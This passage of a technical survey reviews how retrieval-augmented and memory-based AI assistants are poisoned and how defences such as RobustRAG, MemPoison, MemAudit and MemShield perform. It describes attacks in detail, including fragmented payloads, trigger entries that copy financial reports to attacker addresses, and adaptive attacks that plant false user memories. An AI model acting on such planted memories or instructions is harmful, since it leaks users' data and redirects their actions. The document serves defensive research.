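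Limiting the number of similar passages would weaken an attack but not stop it. A screener that recognised five planted passages as versions of one claim could store only one of them. In Zhou and colleagues' HotpotQA tests without a defence, attack success was 97% with five passages and 68% with one. GuardRAG's duplicate check would probably miss most rewordings, because it requires a similarity of at least 0.98. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also merge legitimate documents that differ in an important detail, such as two versions of a contract with different dates.

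Clustering has even fewer planted entries to group in a private memory. GhostWriter needs only one email and one stored entry to redirect Anna's contract, and one entry can't form a cluster.

Short memories also make the wording check unreliable. "Anna prefers to receive contracts as PDFs" and "Anna prefers to hold meetings on Mondays" have seven words each and share the first three. Their ROUGE-L score is 0.43, well above TrustRAG's threshold of 0.25, although they record different facts. A screener for memory entries would need a higher threshold, and probably one that varies with the length of the text.

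Clustering might be more useful against attackers who repeat a claim so that it survives when an assistant condenses a long session into memories. The screener would have to check the original messages, because the repetition can't be found in the resulting entry. But colleagues also repeat important information. If four of them confirm that a deadline has moved to Friday, their messages will form a tight cluster too. The screener could check the senders to distinguish four people from one person writing four times, unless the attacker can write from several accounts.

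## RobustRAG: answering from each passage separately

Clustering filters such as TrustRAG sometimes discard good passages and sometimes keep bad ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which limits how much a few bad passages can change an answer, whatever those passages contain, and so doesn't have to choose which ones to discard.

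RobustRAG works after retrieval and does not flag passages, so it has no true positive rate or false positive rate. A poisoned passage stays in the knowledge base and can affect later answers too. The useful measures are how often the final answer is correct, with and without an attack, and how often it is the answer the attacker wanted.

### Two ways to combine the answers

RobustRAG retrieves $k$ passages, normally ten, and divides them into groups of $\omega$ neighbouring passages, which gives $m = \lceil k/\omega \rceil$ groups. By default, each passage is its own group. The model answers the question from each group alone, or replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant. A planted passage can therefore affect only its own group's answer.

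Combining the answers is harder than counting votes, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues offer two methods for combining them.

Keyword aggregation extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within one answer doesn't raise its count. If $n$ groups gave an answer other than "I don't know", the system keeps every keyword whose count is at least

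$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta).$$

For short answers, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 3. The model then answers the question again without the passages, using the surviving keywords listed in alphabetical order.

Decoding aggregation combines the answers as the model writes them. At each step, the model predicts the next token separately for each group, and the system adds up the probabilities. If the leading token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a margin $\eta$, the system uses the leading token. Otherwise it uses the token the model would have written without any passages. The margin is zero for short answers and larger for long ones, where the model can often continue a sentence without the passages. Unlike keyword aggregation, which works with any model, this method needs token probabilities.

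### Ten passages, and a growing number of planted ones

Suppose a company's assistant retrieves ten passages for "What is Anna's address?" and all ten give her genuine Northfield address. Each passage an attacker plants replaces a genuine one and gives the Westbrook address. The model produces an answer from each of the ten passages, so $\mu$ is min(0.2 × 10, 3), or 2.

For decoding, each place name in the table counts as one token. A genuine passage is assumed to give "Northfield" a probability of 0.9 and "Westbrook" a probability of 0, and a planted passage is assumed to give "Westbrook" a probability of 1.

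| Planted passages | Answers naming Northfield | Answers naming Westbrook | Keywords kept | Decoding totals, Northfield to Westbrook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | Northfield | 8.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | Both | 7.2 to 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | Both | 5.4 to 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Both | 4.5 to 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | Westbrook | 0.9 to 9 |

Decoding gives the right address until the fifth planted passage. Keyword aggregation becomes unreliable at the second one, because the final model receives both names without their counts and could choose either. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.4 and $\beta$ to 4, the values Xiang and colleagues used for long answers, would exclude Westbrook until the fourth planted passage, but a higher threshold also removes correct keywords that only a few passages contain.

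The number of relevant passages matters as much as the number of planted ones. Suppose one passage is planted, only four of the nine genuine ones mention Anna's address, and the other five produce "I don't know". Then $n$ is 5 and $\mu$ is 1, so a single passage is enough to keep "Westbrook".

### What the certificate guarantees

Testing a defence against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Xiang and colleagues therefore calculate, for each test question, the worst answer that any attacker could cause by planting up to $k'$ passages. If $M(r,a)$ scores a response $r$ against the reference answer $a$, the defence has robustness $\tau$ on that question when

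$$M(r',a) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every response } r' \text{ the attacker can cause.}$$

For a question with a short answer, the score is 1 if the reference answer appears in the response and 0 if it doesn't. A certified accuracy of 38% means the response contains the right answer for 38% of the test questions, whatever the planted passages say and wherever they rank. The attacker may know the model, the settings, the knowledge base and the question. The main results are for one planted passage among ten.

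The proof works because an attacker can influence the result in only a few ways, whatever text they write. The simplest case is a multiple-choice question, where the system can take a majority vote. If the nine remaining genuine passages favour one option by more than one vote, one planted passage can't change the winner.

One planted passage can raise any keyword's count by at most one. If the threshold is 2, keywords that appear in at least two genuine answers are always kept and those that appear in none are always dropped, so the attacker controls only the keywords that appear in exactly one. The certification program tries every combination of these, runs the model on each resulting list, and records the worst answer. If there are more than 15 such keywords, the program has too many combinations to check and treats the question as unprotected.

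This argument holds only if the threshold is higher than the number of planted answers. In the example where four genuine passages mentioned the address, the threshold fell to 1 and the attacker could introduce any word. The certification procedure in the paper doesn't check for this. If the code doesn't either, some of the certified figures for keyword aggregation are too high. With ten passages and $\alpha$ at 0.2, the threshold never exceeds 2, so a valid guarantee against two planted passages needs a higher $\alpha$.

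The proof for decoding relies on probabilities never exceeding 1, which means each planted passage can change the gap between two tokens' totals by at most 1. When $\eta$ is zero, a lead of more than $k'$ is therefore safe. When $\eta$ is positive, the attacker may be able to choose between the leading token and the one the model would write without passages. The program follows both, building a tree of every possible answer, and records the worst. If the attacker could introduce a token of their own at any step, certification fails.

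The certificate is a way to evaluate a system on a test set. Calculating it requires the correct answer and passages known to be clean, so a deployed assistant can't tell its user whether a particular answer has this protection.

### Certified and measured accuracy

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from Natural Questions, 100 questions about recent news from RealtimeQA, and 50 requests for biographies. They retrieved the passages with Google Search. The table gives their results for Mistral 7B with one corrupted passage in ten. A language model scored the biographies from 0 to 100.

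| Task | Method | Score, no attack | Certified score | Score under PoisonedRAG | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | Keyword | 71 | 38 | 72 | 15% |
| RealtimeQA | Decoding | 62 | 37 | 56 | 11% |
| Natural Questions | Keyword | 61 | 26 | 64 | 12% |
| Natural Questions | Decoding | 62 | 29 | 63 | 7% |
| Biographies | Keyword | 64.8 | 46.6 | 61.6 | 0% |
| Biographies | Decoding, $\eta = 1$ | 71.2 | 45.6 (estimate) | 71.0 | 0% |

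Without a defence, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 80% of RealtimeQA questions, and accuracy fell from 69% to 16%. RobustRAG prevented most of this damage. If the certificate is sound, keyword aggregation's accuracy on RealtimeQA under the best possible attack is between 38% and 72%.

The guarantees weaken as more passages are planted. On multiple-choice questions, more than half the answers were still certified correct when three of ten passages were corrupted, but on short-answer questions certified accuracy had fallen to zero by the time five were. The guarantees are also weaker against an attacker who can alter any existing passage than against one who can only plant a new passage, which pushes out the lowest-ranked one. With a slightly higher threshold than in the table, keyword aggregation's certified accuracy on RealtimeQA was 38% against a planted passage and 28% against an altered one.

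In these tests, RobustRAG reduced accuracy on short answers only slightly, apart from a seven-point drop with decoding on RealtimeQA. Putting three passages in each group removed that drop but weakened the guarantee. Mistral scored 78.4 on biographies without the defense. RobustRAG lowered scores more on biographies than on short answers, because a list of keywords preserves little of a long answer.

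Keyword aggregation needs 11 model calls for ten passages. On Xiang and colleagues' hardware, RobustRAG took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval, because each call reads a single passage and the calls can run at the same time. Zhou and colleagues, who developed TrustRAG, found it 11 to 12 times slower, perhaps because they ran the calls one after another.

### How it did in other researchers' tests

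Zhou and colleagues compared keyword aggregation with their own method, using one PoisonedRAG passage per question. The last column shows how often the model answered correctly without retrieval.

| Model and dataset | Attack success, no defence to RobustRAG | Accuracy without attack, no defence to RobustRAG | Accuracy without retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, HotpotQA | 68% to 27% | 78% to 54% | 57% |
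| Mistral-Nemo-12B, Natural Questions | 51% to 9% | 69% to 57% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 81% to 50% | 71% to 54% | 38% |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 48% to 27% | 82% to 54% | 64% |
| GPT-4o, Natural Questions | 39% to 28% | 76% to 45% | 76% |

These results are much less favourable than those Xiang and colleagues reported. RobustRAG lowered GPT-4o's accuracy below what the model would have achieved without any passages.

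A rival team ran this test, and its settings may not have suited RobustRAG. The planted passage made up one in five of those retrieved. If RobustRAG also received five passages, with $\alpha$ at its usual 0.2, the threshold could never exceed 1 and the filter would have kept every keyword. But Zhou and colleagues count 11 model calls per question, which suggests ten passages, so it is unclear how far the settings explain the result.

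Other tests suggest that RobustRAG lowers accuracy with some models but not others. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who proposed another competing method, *PRA-RAG*, found that RobustRAG raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on clean Natural Questions passages from 61% to 67% but lowered Vicuna 7B's from 67% to 48%. RobustRAG reduced the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate to 9% with Mistral and 8% with Vicuna.

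RobustRAG is poorly suited to HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. According to *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), the separate answers on HotpotQA are always "I don't know". If so, no keywords would remain, and the final model would have to answer from its training. This would fit Mistral-Nemo's scores of 54% with RobustRAG and 57% without retrieval. But Llama scored 16 points higher with RobustRAG than without retrieval, so some single passages must have been enough. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer. They suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones, but leave this to future work.

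### Successors that weight passages or relax the isolation

Three of RobustRAG's developers also worked on *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025). Like RobustRAG, it first generates a separate answer from each passage, but it uses these answers only to choose passages. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions, and the system finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked passages. The answering model then reads the chosen passages together, so it no longer has to work from a list of keywords.

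If the contradiction checks were perfect and fewer than half the passages were malicious, the chosen set would contain all the genuine passages and only those. With imperfect checks, the guarantee allows at most a fifth of the passages to be malicious, and it holds only with high probability when there are many passages. It also assumes that genuine passages agree with each other and that malicious ones contradict them. In the example with Anna, three passages naming Northfield would outnumber two naming Westbrook.

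The table compares the two methods with ten passages, one of which contains an injected instruction. The score under attack is the lower of two, one with the instruction in the top-ranked passage and the other with it in the lowest-ranked passage.

| Model and task | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, attacked | ReliabilityRAG, no attack | ReliabilityRAG, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, RealtimeQA | 56 | 53 | 70 | 60 |
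| Mistral 7B, biographies | 58.6 | 56.5 | 73.5 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RealtimeQA | 71 | 68 | 76 | 70 |
| GPT-4o-mini, biographies | 61.2 | 60.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 |

ReliabilityRAG did better than RobustRAG throughout, and the gap was largest on biographies. RobustRAG usually lost fewer points under attack, but it started from a lower score. Without a defense, Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA was 64% in these tests, so a team that included RobustRAG's developers also found that keyword aggregation reduced accuracy.

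For larger collections, Shen and colleagues draw 20 random pairs from 50 passages and compare the answers from each pair. Each passage is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked above it, so the top passage appears in about 19% of pairs, while the lowest-ranked has about a 2% chance of appearing in any of the 20. On RealtimeQA with Mistral, accuracy stayed at 72% when the injected instruction was in the lowest-ranked passage, but fell to 54% when it was in the top one. In another test, the method still performed reasonably well with the lowest-ranked 40% of passages corrupted, while RobustRAG's accuracy fell much faster. Under these weights, however, those passages account for less than 4% of the draws.

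PRA-RAG replaces the separate answers with a calculation on embeddings. It retrieves eight passages and considers all 56 possible sets of three. It picks the set at the centre of the smallest region of embedding space that holds more than half of the other sets, then gives the model a weighted average of that set's embeddings. In Tan and colleagues' tests, PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question and RobustRAG took 26 or 27. It is unclear how they supplied an averaged embedding to GPT-3.5 and GPT-5-mini, which take text through their public interfaces.

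PRA-RAG requires more than half the sets to be free of planted passages. With one planted passage, 35 of the 56 sets are clean, but with two, only 20 are. Unlike RobustRAG's guarantee, PRA-RAG's limits how far the averaged embedding can turn. For PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with Mistral, that limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which gives little assurance that the answer is right. In practice, PRA-RAG reduced attack success on HotpotQA with Mistral to 3%, compared with 24% for RobustRAG, but only 37% of its answers were correct, compared with 56% for RobustRAG.

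Two other systems change the steps before the answers are combined. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) points out that in RobustRAG the model still reads each raw passage, including any instructions in it, and proposes converting passages into structured claims first. *Socrates-RAG* (2026) searches for further independent evidence when the first passages conflict. In a test on 48 artificial worlds, it raised "safe accuracy" by 14.6 percentage points, a net gain of seven worlds.

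### Why the guarantee transfers poorly to personal memory

RobustRAG can protect an answer only when the useful passages outnumber the malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues consider web search, where many sites report the same fact and an attacker has to work to reach the top results. A personal memory, however, may contain a preference only once. If one genuine entry records that the user wants replies in French and one planted entry records German, there is no majority. A threshold high enough to exclude the planted entry would also exclude the genuine one.

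An attacker may also supply most of the relevant entries. Sending five emails about Anna's address takes little more effort than sending one, and an assistant that acts on a false entry can store copies of it in its own records. RobustRAG would count each copy as a separate passage. A-MemGuard's comparison between memories has the same weakness.

RobustRAG can also suppress genuine updates, as other consistency checks can. If one entry gives Anna's new address and six give her old one, decoding would favour the old address and keyword aggregation would discard the new one.

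Many requests also need several memories at once. To send Anna a contract in the format she prefers, the assistant needs her address, her preference for PDFs and the location of the latest draft. Putting more entries in each group might bring these together, but it would also expose more genuine entries to each planted one. The method suits standing instructions even less. "Always reply in French" doesn't answer a question about a deadline, so the model would probably reply "I don't know" from that entry, and the system would ignore the instruction.

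Ranking is also less useful in a memory system. In web search, a high rank is some evidence that a page is reliable, but a memory system usually ranks entries by similarity to the request, and GhostWriter's emails are written to maximise that similarity. Weights based on who wrote each entry would suit a memory system better, but Shen and colleagues tested only weights based on search rank.

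## MemPoison: payloads split across several entries

Unlike RobustRAG, most assistants read all retrieved entries together, so an attacker can split a payload across several entries and let the assistant combine the pieces.

Gao, Xia and colleagues at Nanjing University built *MemPoison*, a benchmark that tests defences against attacks of this kind with 1,227 cases at three levels. (A separate 2026 paper, also called *MemPoison*, presents an attack that plants backdoors in agents with selective memory.)

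| Level | What the attacker plants | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entry | One harmful statement | The production API has moved to deploy.attacker.com | 353 |
| Fragments | Several plausible statements, made at different times | Three remarks about a deployment server | 253 |
| Trigger | One entry that affects only certain later requests | An instruction to send a blind copy of each end-of-month financial report to audit@attacker.com | 621 |

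A deployment server is a machine that receives new versions of a company's software. In the fragment example, the attacker mentions in one conversation that there are two deployment environments (which may be true), in another that the new one has lower latency, and in a third that the new one's URL is deploy.attacker.com. If the user later asks for a deployment to the faster environment, the assistant can combine the three remarks and send the company's code to the attacker.

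The researchers generated 12,760 candidate cases, cut them to 2,575 with automatic filters and quotas, and reviewed those by hand. They rejected 1,007 and marked 726 for major revision. They must have kept 385 of those 726 to reach the final total. Most of the rejected cases were single entries, often rejected for being too explicit or too easy to detect. Most of the cases that needed revision were sets of fragments that didn't cause the intended harm when combined. The benchmark therefore leaves out the most obvious single-entry attacks and favours fragments that work. An attacker who can't test fragments in advance would probably succeed less often than the benchmark's cases do.

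### How often the attacks changed behaviour

Gao and colleagues ran the cases on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3 Flash, with three memory designs. One design stores each item whole, another splits items into single facts, and the third keeps the original items alongside summaries. For each request, the system retrieves the three entries that share the most words with the request.

The main measure is the behavioural corruption rate, the share of attacked requests to which the model gives the attacker's answer. A program decides this by comparing the words of the model's answer with those of the attacker's answer and the correct one. The researchers also had two people label 800 answers. The researchers' figures imply that, among the answers on which the two people agreed, the program labelled 265 as corrupted. The people labelled 193 of these as corrupted, 63 as ambiguous and nine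 as correct. The rates below may therefore be too high, though this matters less when comparing defences. Clean accuracy is the share of requests that the model answers correctly without an attack.

| Defence | Single entry | Fragments | Trigger | All attacks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 62.55% | 94.40% |
| Write-time consistency check | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 20.09% | 93.71% |
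| Language-model judge | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 17.84% | 93.81% |
| Source weighting at retrieval | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 52.42% | 93.98% |
| Combined defence | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 10.70% | 93.77% |
| Plain perplexity filter | 50.49% | 45.18% | 68.75% | 58.64% | 61.28% |

Trigger attacks worked best when there was no defence. An instruction about the financial report probably has no conflicting entry in memory, whereas a false server address competes with the correct one.

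The perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model rates as improbable, did little to stop the attacks and reduced the assistant's accuracy by a third. It probably rejected ordinary technical records, such as URLs and configuration values. Single-entry attacks succeeded more often with the filter in place, perhaps because it removed correct entries that would have contradicted the false ones.

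The consistency check compares a candidate with each trusted entry and calculates a risk score

$$r = \min(1,\; 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u),$$

where $a$ measures how many words the two share, $s$ indicates whether they contain different web or email addresses, and $u$ indicates whether the candidate contains a word of change, such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects the candidate if any score exceeds 0.58.

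Suppose the store holds the correct address of the production API, and the false notice has a word overlap of 0.6 with that entry. The notice scores 0.27 + 0.35 = 0.62, even if "migrated" doesn't count as a word of change, so the check rejects it. A genuine notice with the same wording and another new address would also score 0.62. The first two remarks about the deployment server contain no address and no word of change, so they can't score above 0.45. The third remark passes unless it has an overlap above 0.51 with a trusted entry that gives a different address.

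The combined defence adds a filter for unusual text and the source weighting from the table, so part of it acts at retrieval. Source weighting multiplies an entry's relevance by 1.0 for entries from the original background, 0.7 for user input, 0.4 for tools and 0.3 for other agents. Source weighting alone cut successful fragment attacks by two thirds, probably because pushing one fragment out of the top three breaks up the set. But in this benchmark the background entries are all harmless and every planted entry comes through a channel with a lower weight, so the weights nearly identify the poisoned entries, whereas in a working assistant genuine updates arrive through the same channels as attacks.

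The stable clean accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the clean test adds nothing to memory beyond the background entries, which the consistency check and the unusual-text filter admit without screening. The test therefore doesn't measure how many harmless updates those two defences would reject. The researchers set the judge's threshold aiming to keep 85% of harmless memories, a false positive rate of about 15%. In a separate test, a control that rejected every update still had a corruption rate of 3.70%, so the combined defence's 3.94% on single entries is close to the lowest rate the benchmark can register. With that control, the assistant answered only 2.20% of requests that depended on a legitimate update.

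### Removing the poison and running the request again

To find out which entries caused the harm, the researchers took attacks that had passed any screening and reached the retrieved set. They removed the planted entry from that set, left everything else unchanged, and ran the request again. When a payload was split across several entries, they removed all of its fragments at once.

| Level | Corruption rate with the planted text | After removing it |
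|---|---|---|
| Single entry | 37.39% | 1.06% |
| Fragments | 86.22% | 1.82% |
| Trigger | 53.92% | 2.99% |

The planted text was responsible. The results were similar when the researchers deleted it from the store and let the system retrieve other entries instead.

Under the write-time defences, 83.6% of fragment sets contributed to harm once the system had retrieved all their parts. This criterion is generous, because it counts any fall in the answer's similarity to the attacker's answer. Still, a complete set was more dangerous than a single false entry. One likely reason is that the system retrieves only three entries, so a set of two or three leaves room for at most one correct entry.

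Fragments often fail before that point. In 38.59% of fragment attacks under write-time defences, the system stored every part but didn't retrieve them all for the same request. A larger store makes this more likely. In a test with the memory system Mem0 and embedding-based retrieval, increasing the history from 50 to 500 entries lowered the corruption rate for fragments from 31% to 12% with Qwen3-32B and from 38% to 8% with GPT-5. Adding keyword matching to the retrieval raised the rates at 500 entries to 38% and 41%, respectively. An attacker could presumably also tune each fragment to resemble the expected request, as GhostWriter does with whole payloads.

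Gao and colleagues also checked whether the harm really depended on several fragments. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the effects of removing each of two fragments alone and $\Delta_{12}$ the effect of removing both, they calculate

$$\Omega = \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 - \Delta_{12}.$$

When the harm needs both fragments, removing either one has the same effect as removing both, and $\Omega$ equals $\Delta_{12}$. $\Omega$ is zero when one fragment causes all the harm, and negative when either fragment is enough alone. The average $\Delta_{12}$ was 0.478 and the average $\Omega$ was 0.176, which suggests that one fragment often caused most of the harm. The deployment example fits this pattern, since only the third remark contains the attacker's address. A screener that compared each new server name with a list of the company's own servers could stop the attack at that remark, without considering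 the other two.

### Is the blind spot structural?

The researchers conclude that write-time screening has a structural blind spot, because the screener must either admit plausible fragments and dormant entries or block useful information. Wei and colleagues make a similar argument for their retrieval-time defence, A-MemGuard, and cite a benchmark in which language-model detectors missed 66% of poisoned entries.

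The trigger attacks give this claim little support. An instruction to copy financial reports to an outside address describes the harmful act openly, and a screener can flag it without information about when the next report is due. The judge reduced successful trigger attacks by 75%, about as much as single-entry attacks (73%), but reduced fragment attacks by only 57%. Many cases in the benchmark are variants of one another. When the researchers weighted the 373 families of variants equally, the reductions were 80% for both trigger and single-entry attacks and 64% for fragment attacks. The consistency check did worse than the judge on trigger attacks, probably because a new instruction often contradicts nothing in memory.

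It is unclear how many of the 621 trigger cases are this explicit. Wei and colleagues' example, a rule to put urgent-looking emails first, illustrates the problem better because the rule doesn't mention a harmful act.

Fragments are especially hard to detect because each one can be true and ordinary. If a company does have two deployment environments, even a very capable judge would find nothing wrong with an entry recording this. Pan and colleagues include an even harder attack in their MemForm benchmark. It changes only which experiences an agent keeps from a fixed pool, so every record can be genuine.

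However, this weakness comes from checking entries in isolation, and a write-time screener doesn't have to do that. When the last fragment arrives, the others are already in the store, so a screener that reads the store can see the whole payload. The judge in the benchmark was Qwen3-8B, a small model, and it received only a shortened summary of the existing memory. Its 22.42% on fragments doesn't show how a more capable judge would do with the full text of the relevant entries.

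Even then, screening would fail to stop some combinations. For example, the attacker might plant only the URL of the "new environment", and the user might later record, correctly, that the company's new environment is faster. The user's entry would complete the payload, but rejecting it would discard a legitimate record.

### Checking neighbours and re-screening the store

Checking every combination of entries becomes impractical as the store grows. A store of 500 entries contains 124,750 pairs and 20,708,500 groups of three. At one judge call per second, the pairs would take about 35 hours and the groups of three about 240 days. Screening each entry on arrival takes fewer calls, because only combinations that include the new entry need checking, but the 500th entry still belongs to 499 pairs and 124,251 groups of three.

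A screener could instead give the judge the candidate entry and its ten nearest neighbours in a single prompt. The neighbours are likely to include the payload's other fragments, because all the fragments must resemble the same request and so, like PoisonedRAG's passages, tend to lie close together. But an assistant that searches its memory several times during a task can still combine entries that have little in common.

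The closest test of neighbour comparison used MINJA, whose planted records are not fragments. In *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that deletes the entries that most contradict their nearest neighbours. Attack success was between 50% and 83% before the filter and between 58% and 79% after it, and it rose in two of the six tests. Fragments would be even harder for such a filter to catch because they agree with one another. To detect them, the judge would have to work out what neighbouring entries imply together rather than look for contradictions.

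Periodic re-screening can check more of the store at once. If entries average 30 tokens, 500 of them total 15,000 tokens, which current models can read in one prompt, so the number of combinations doesn't rule out screening a private memory of this size. However, *MemPoison* doesn't test whether a judge would notice three related remarks among 500 entries. A screener would have to divide larger stores into groups by topic, because random grouping would usually separate the fragments. If it divided 500 entries into random groups of 20, three fragments would land in the same group only 0.14% of the time. Re-screening also leaves the assistant exposed between checks.

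MemAudit starts only after the assistant has done something harmful. It deletes each retrieved entry in turn, replays the request and measures how much of the harm disappears. It combines this measure with a score for how much each entry contradicts similar ones, then deletes the highest-ranked entries. With GPT-4o, MemAudit reduced MINJA's success rate from 70% to zero on multiple-choice questions and from 83.3% to zero on a shopping task.

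These results depend heavily on the weight given to each signal. They come from a weight of 0.6 on the replay signal, and at 0.4 or 0.8, 19% to 40% of attacks still succeeded. Tan and colleagues compared the weights on the same tasks they used for their main results, so the zero success rates may not hold for new attacks. MemAudit also became much less effective once about a quarter of the store was poisoned, with attacks succeeding 40% to 70% of the time on the questions and 80% to 87% on the shopping task.

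Deleting one entry at a time should work well when every fragment is necessary, because removing any one of them stops the harm. It works poorly on duplicates, so an attacker could plant every fragment twice. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when many MPBench attacks shared one store. An assistant sometimes acted on an attack without retrieving that attack's own entry, because other attacks had left similar text. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) raises the same problem for anomaly checks in general.

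### MemShield: who wrote the entries, and when

An attacker who plants several entries may leave a pattern in the store's records even if the text looks innocent. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, look for this pattern in the entries that a system retrieves for a request, normally four. Their first check ignores the text and calculates three numbers:

- The time score is the share of pairs of entries written within a set interval of each other.
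- The writer score is one minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries.
- The context score is the largest share of entries with the same context tag, such as a session label.

The first row below is an example from *MemShield*. The other two apply the same formulas to invented cases.

| Four retrieved entries | Time | Writer | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three planted entries from one account, seconds apart in one session, and one from Wikipedia | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
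| Three deployment fragments from one account on different days, and one genuine entry by someone else | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Four facts that a user mentions within minutes in one conversation | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A logistic formula combines the three numbers into one score, and MemShield flags the set if the score exceeds the 95th percentile for harmless sets. The first row scored 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78. The deployment fragments would look much less coordinated than the first row, while the user's own four facts would look as coordinated as four entries can.

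Sets that pass this check go to a language-model judge, which examines each entry together with its writer, time and context. The judge estimates the probability that each entry is malicious, and the highest of these probabilities is the set's score $M$. MemShield chooses the threshold for $M$ by split conformal calibration, which limits false positives without assuming that the judge is accurate.

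The idea is simple. Suppose the judge scores 30 harmless sets, and the threshold is the highest of those scores. If a new harmless set comes from the same source as the other 30, each of the 31 is equally likely to have the highest score. The new set therefore exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 1/31, or about 3.2%. MemShield states a looser bound,

$$\Pr(M > \hat\tau \mid \text{harmless}) \le \alpha + \frac{1}{N+1},$$

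where $\hat\tau$ is the threshold, $\alpha$ the chosen error rate and $N$ the number of harmless sets. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $N = 30$, the bound is about 8.2%.

The bound holds on average over possible calibration samples, so one unlucky sample can give a higher rate. Like MEMSAD's calibration, it fails if the user's memories change. A judge can also meet the bound without catching any attacks. With Mistral 7B as the judge, nearly every entry received a probability close to 1, so the calibrated threshold was 1.0 and the judge flagged no attacks.

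In the workshop abstract of *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das say their results fall within the 8.2% bound on false positives. But the conference slides give an average false positive rate of 9.6%, with rates above 10% in 23 of the 48 test settings. The bound covers only the judge, not the check on writers and times, which has its own false positive rate of about 5% by design. Each setting had only 30 harmless sets, so one false alarm changes its rate by more than three percentage points.

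Across the 48 settings, the judge alone caught 38% of poisoned sets on average. The check on writers, times and contexts, which runs first, caught 99%, and adding the judge did not raise that figure. Deshmukh and colleagues report that MemShield needs 67.8% fewer judge calls than judging every entry. But two thirds of the test sets were poisoned, and the first check flagged almost all of them without a judge call. In ordinary use, where attacks are rare, nearly every set would go to the judge, and the saving would be closer to 5%.

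The true positive rate fell to 73% when the attacker used several accounts, to 87% when the attacker spaced out the writes, and to 47% when the attacker evaded all three measures at once. It was also 73% when only two of the retrieved entries were planted. MemShield does not cover attacks through a single entry, including the benchmark's trigger attacks.

The writer, time and session are already known when an entry arrives, so a screener could run the same check on the entry and its nearest neighbours before storing it. This would make most sense for a shared memory, where several related entries from one new account are unusual. In a private memory, the user or the assistant writes almost everything, often several entries in one conversation, so the check would keep flagging the owner's normal activity.

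## Sleeper memory poisoning: attackers who adapt to the defence

MemShield caught far fewer poisoned sets once the attacker tried to evade its checks. Several other screeners, including AM-Sentry, have never been tested against an adaptive attacker, one who revises the payload using knowledge of the defence or feedback from it.

Pulipaka and colleagues built an attacker that adapts to the defence. In their attack, a document that the user gives to an assistant makes it store a false memory about that user. They call this sleeper memory poisoning because the memory has no effect until its subject comes up in a later conversation.

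### A false memory about the user

A marketing page might make an assistant store a memory that its user prefers a certain brand. A more harmful document might plant a memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to an outside address. The attacker controls only the document and can't read the user's memory or take part in the later conversation.

The test set has 700 pairs, each with an ordinary document and a false memory to plant. The documents come from 15 sources, including news articles, court decisions, emails and code. In 500 pairs, the memory concerns the assistant's behaviour in conversation, such as which products or political views it favours. In the other 200, it concerns actions the assistant takes with its tools, such as sending data to an outsider. The attacker uses one payload template with a slot for the memory and doesn't have to reword it for each new document.

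The researchers tested six models with two memory designs. In the tool-based design, the model that answers the user also decides what to save. In the other design, a separate manager model saves memories after each exchange. The manager receives the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so a false memory reaches the manager only if the assistant repeats it. The table shows how often the system stored an entry with the meaning the attacker intended.

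| Model | Behaviour, tool | Behaviour, manager | Actions, tool | Actions, manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |

Test results depend greatly on the choice of attack. An earlier attack, disguised as a product review, entered GPT-5.5's tool-based memory in only 4.2% of the behaviour cases, so testing with that attack alone would have made GPT-5.5 look fairly safe.

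How often a model stores false memories also depends on the software around it. On a sample of 100 pairs, GPT-5.5 stored 97% of the false memories in a setup modelled on ChatGPT, 3% in one modelled on Claude and 1% in one modelled on Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 36% in the Claude setup and 77% in the ChatGPT setup. The setups differ in their system prompts, memory tools and the way they present documents. The researchers had to reconstruct parts of them from leaked prompts.

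To check these reconstructions, the researchers tried 25 attacks on each of four public websites. The attacks worked 24 times on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude, 22 on Kimi and 16 on Gemini. All the attacks had already succeeded in the simulation, so these figures don't estimate how often a new attack would work.

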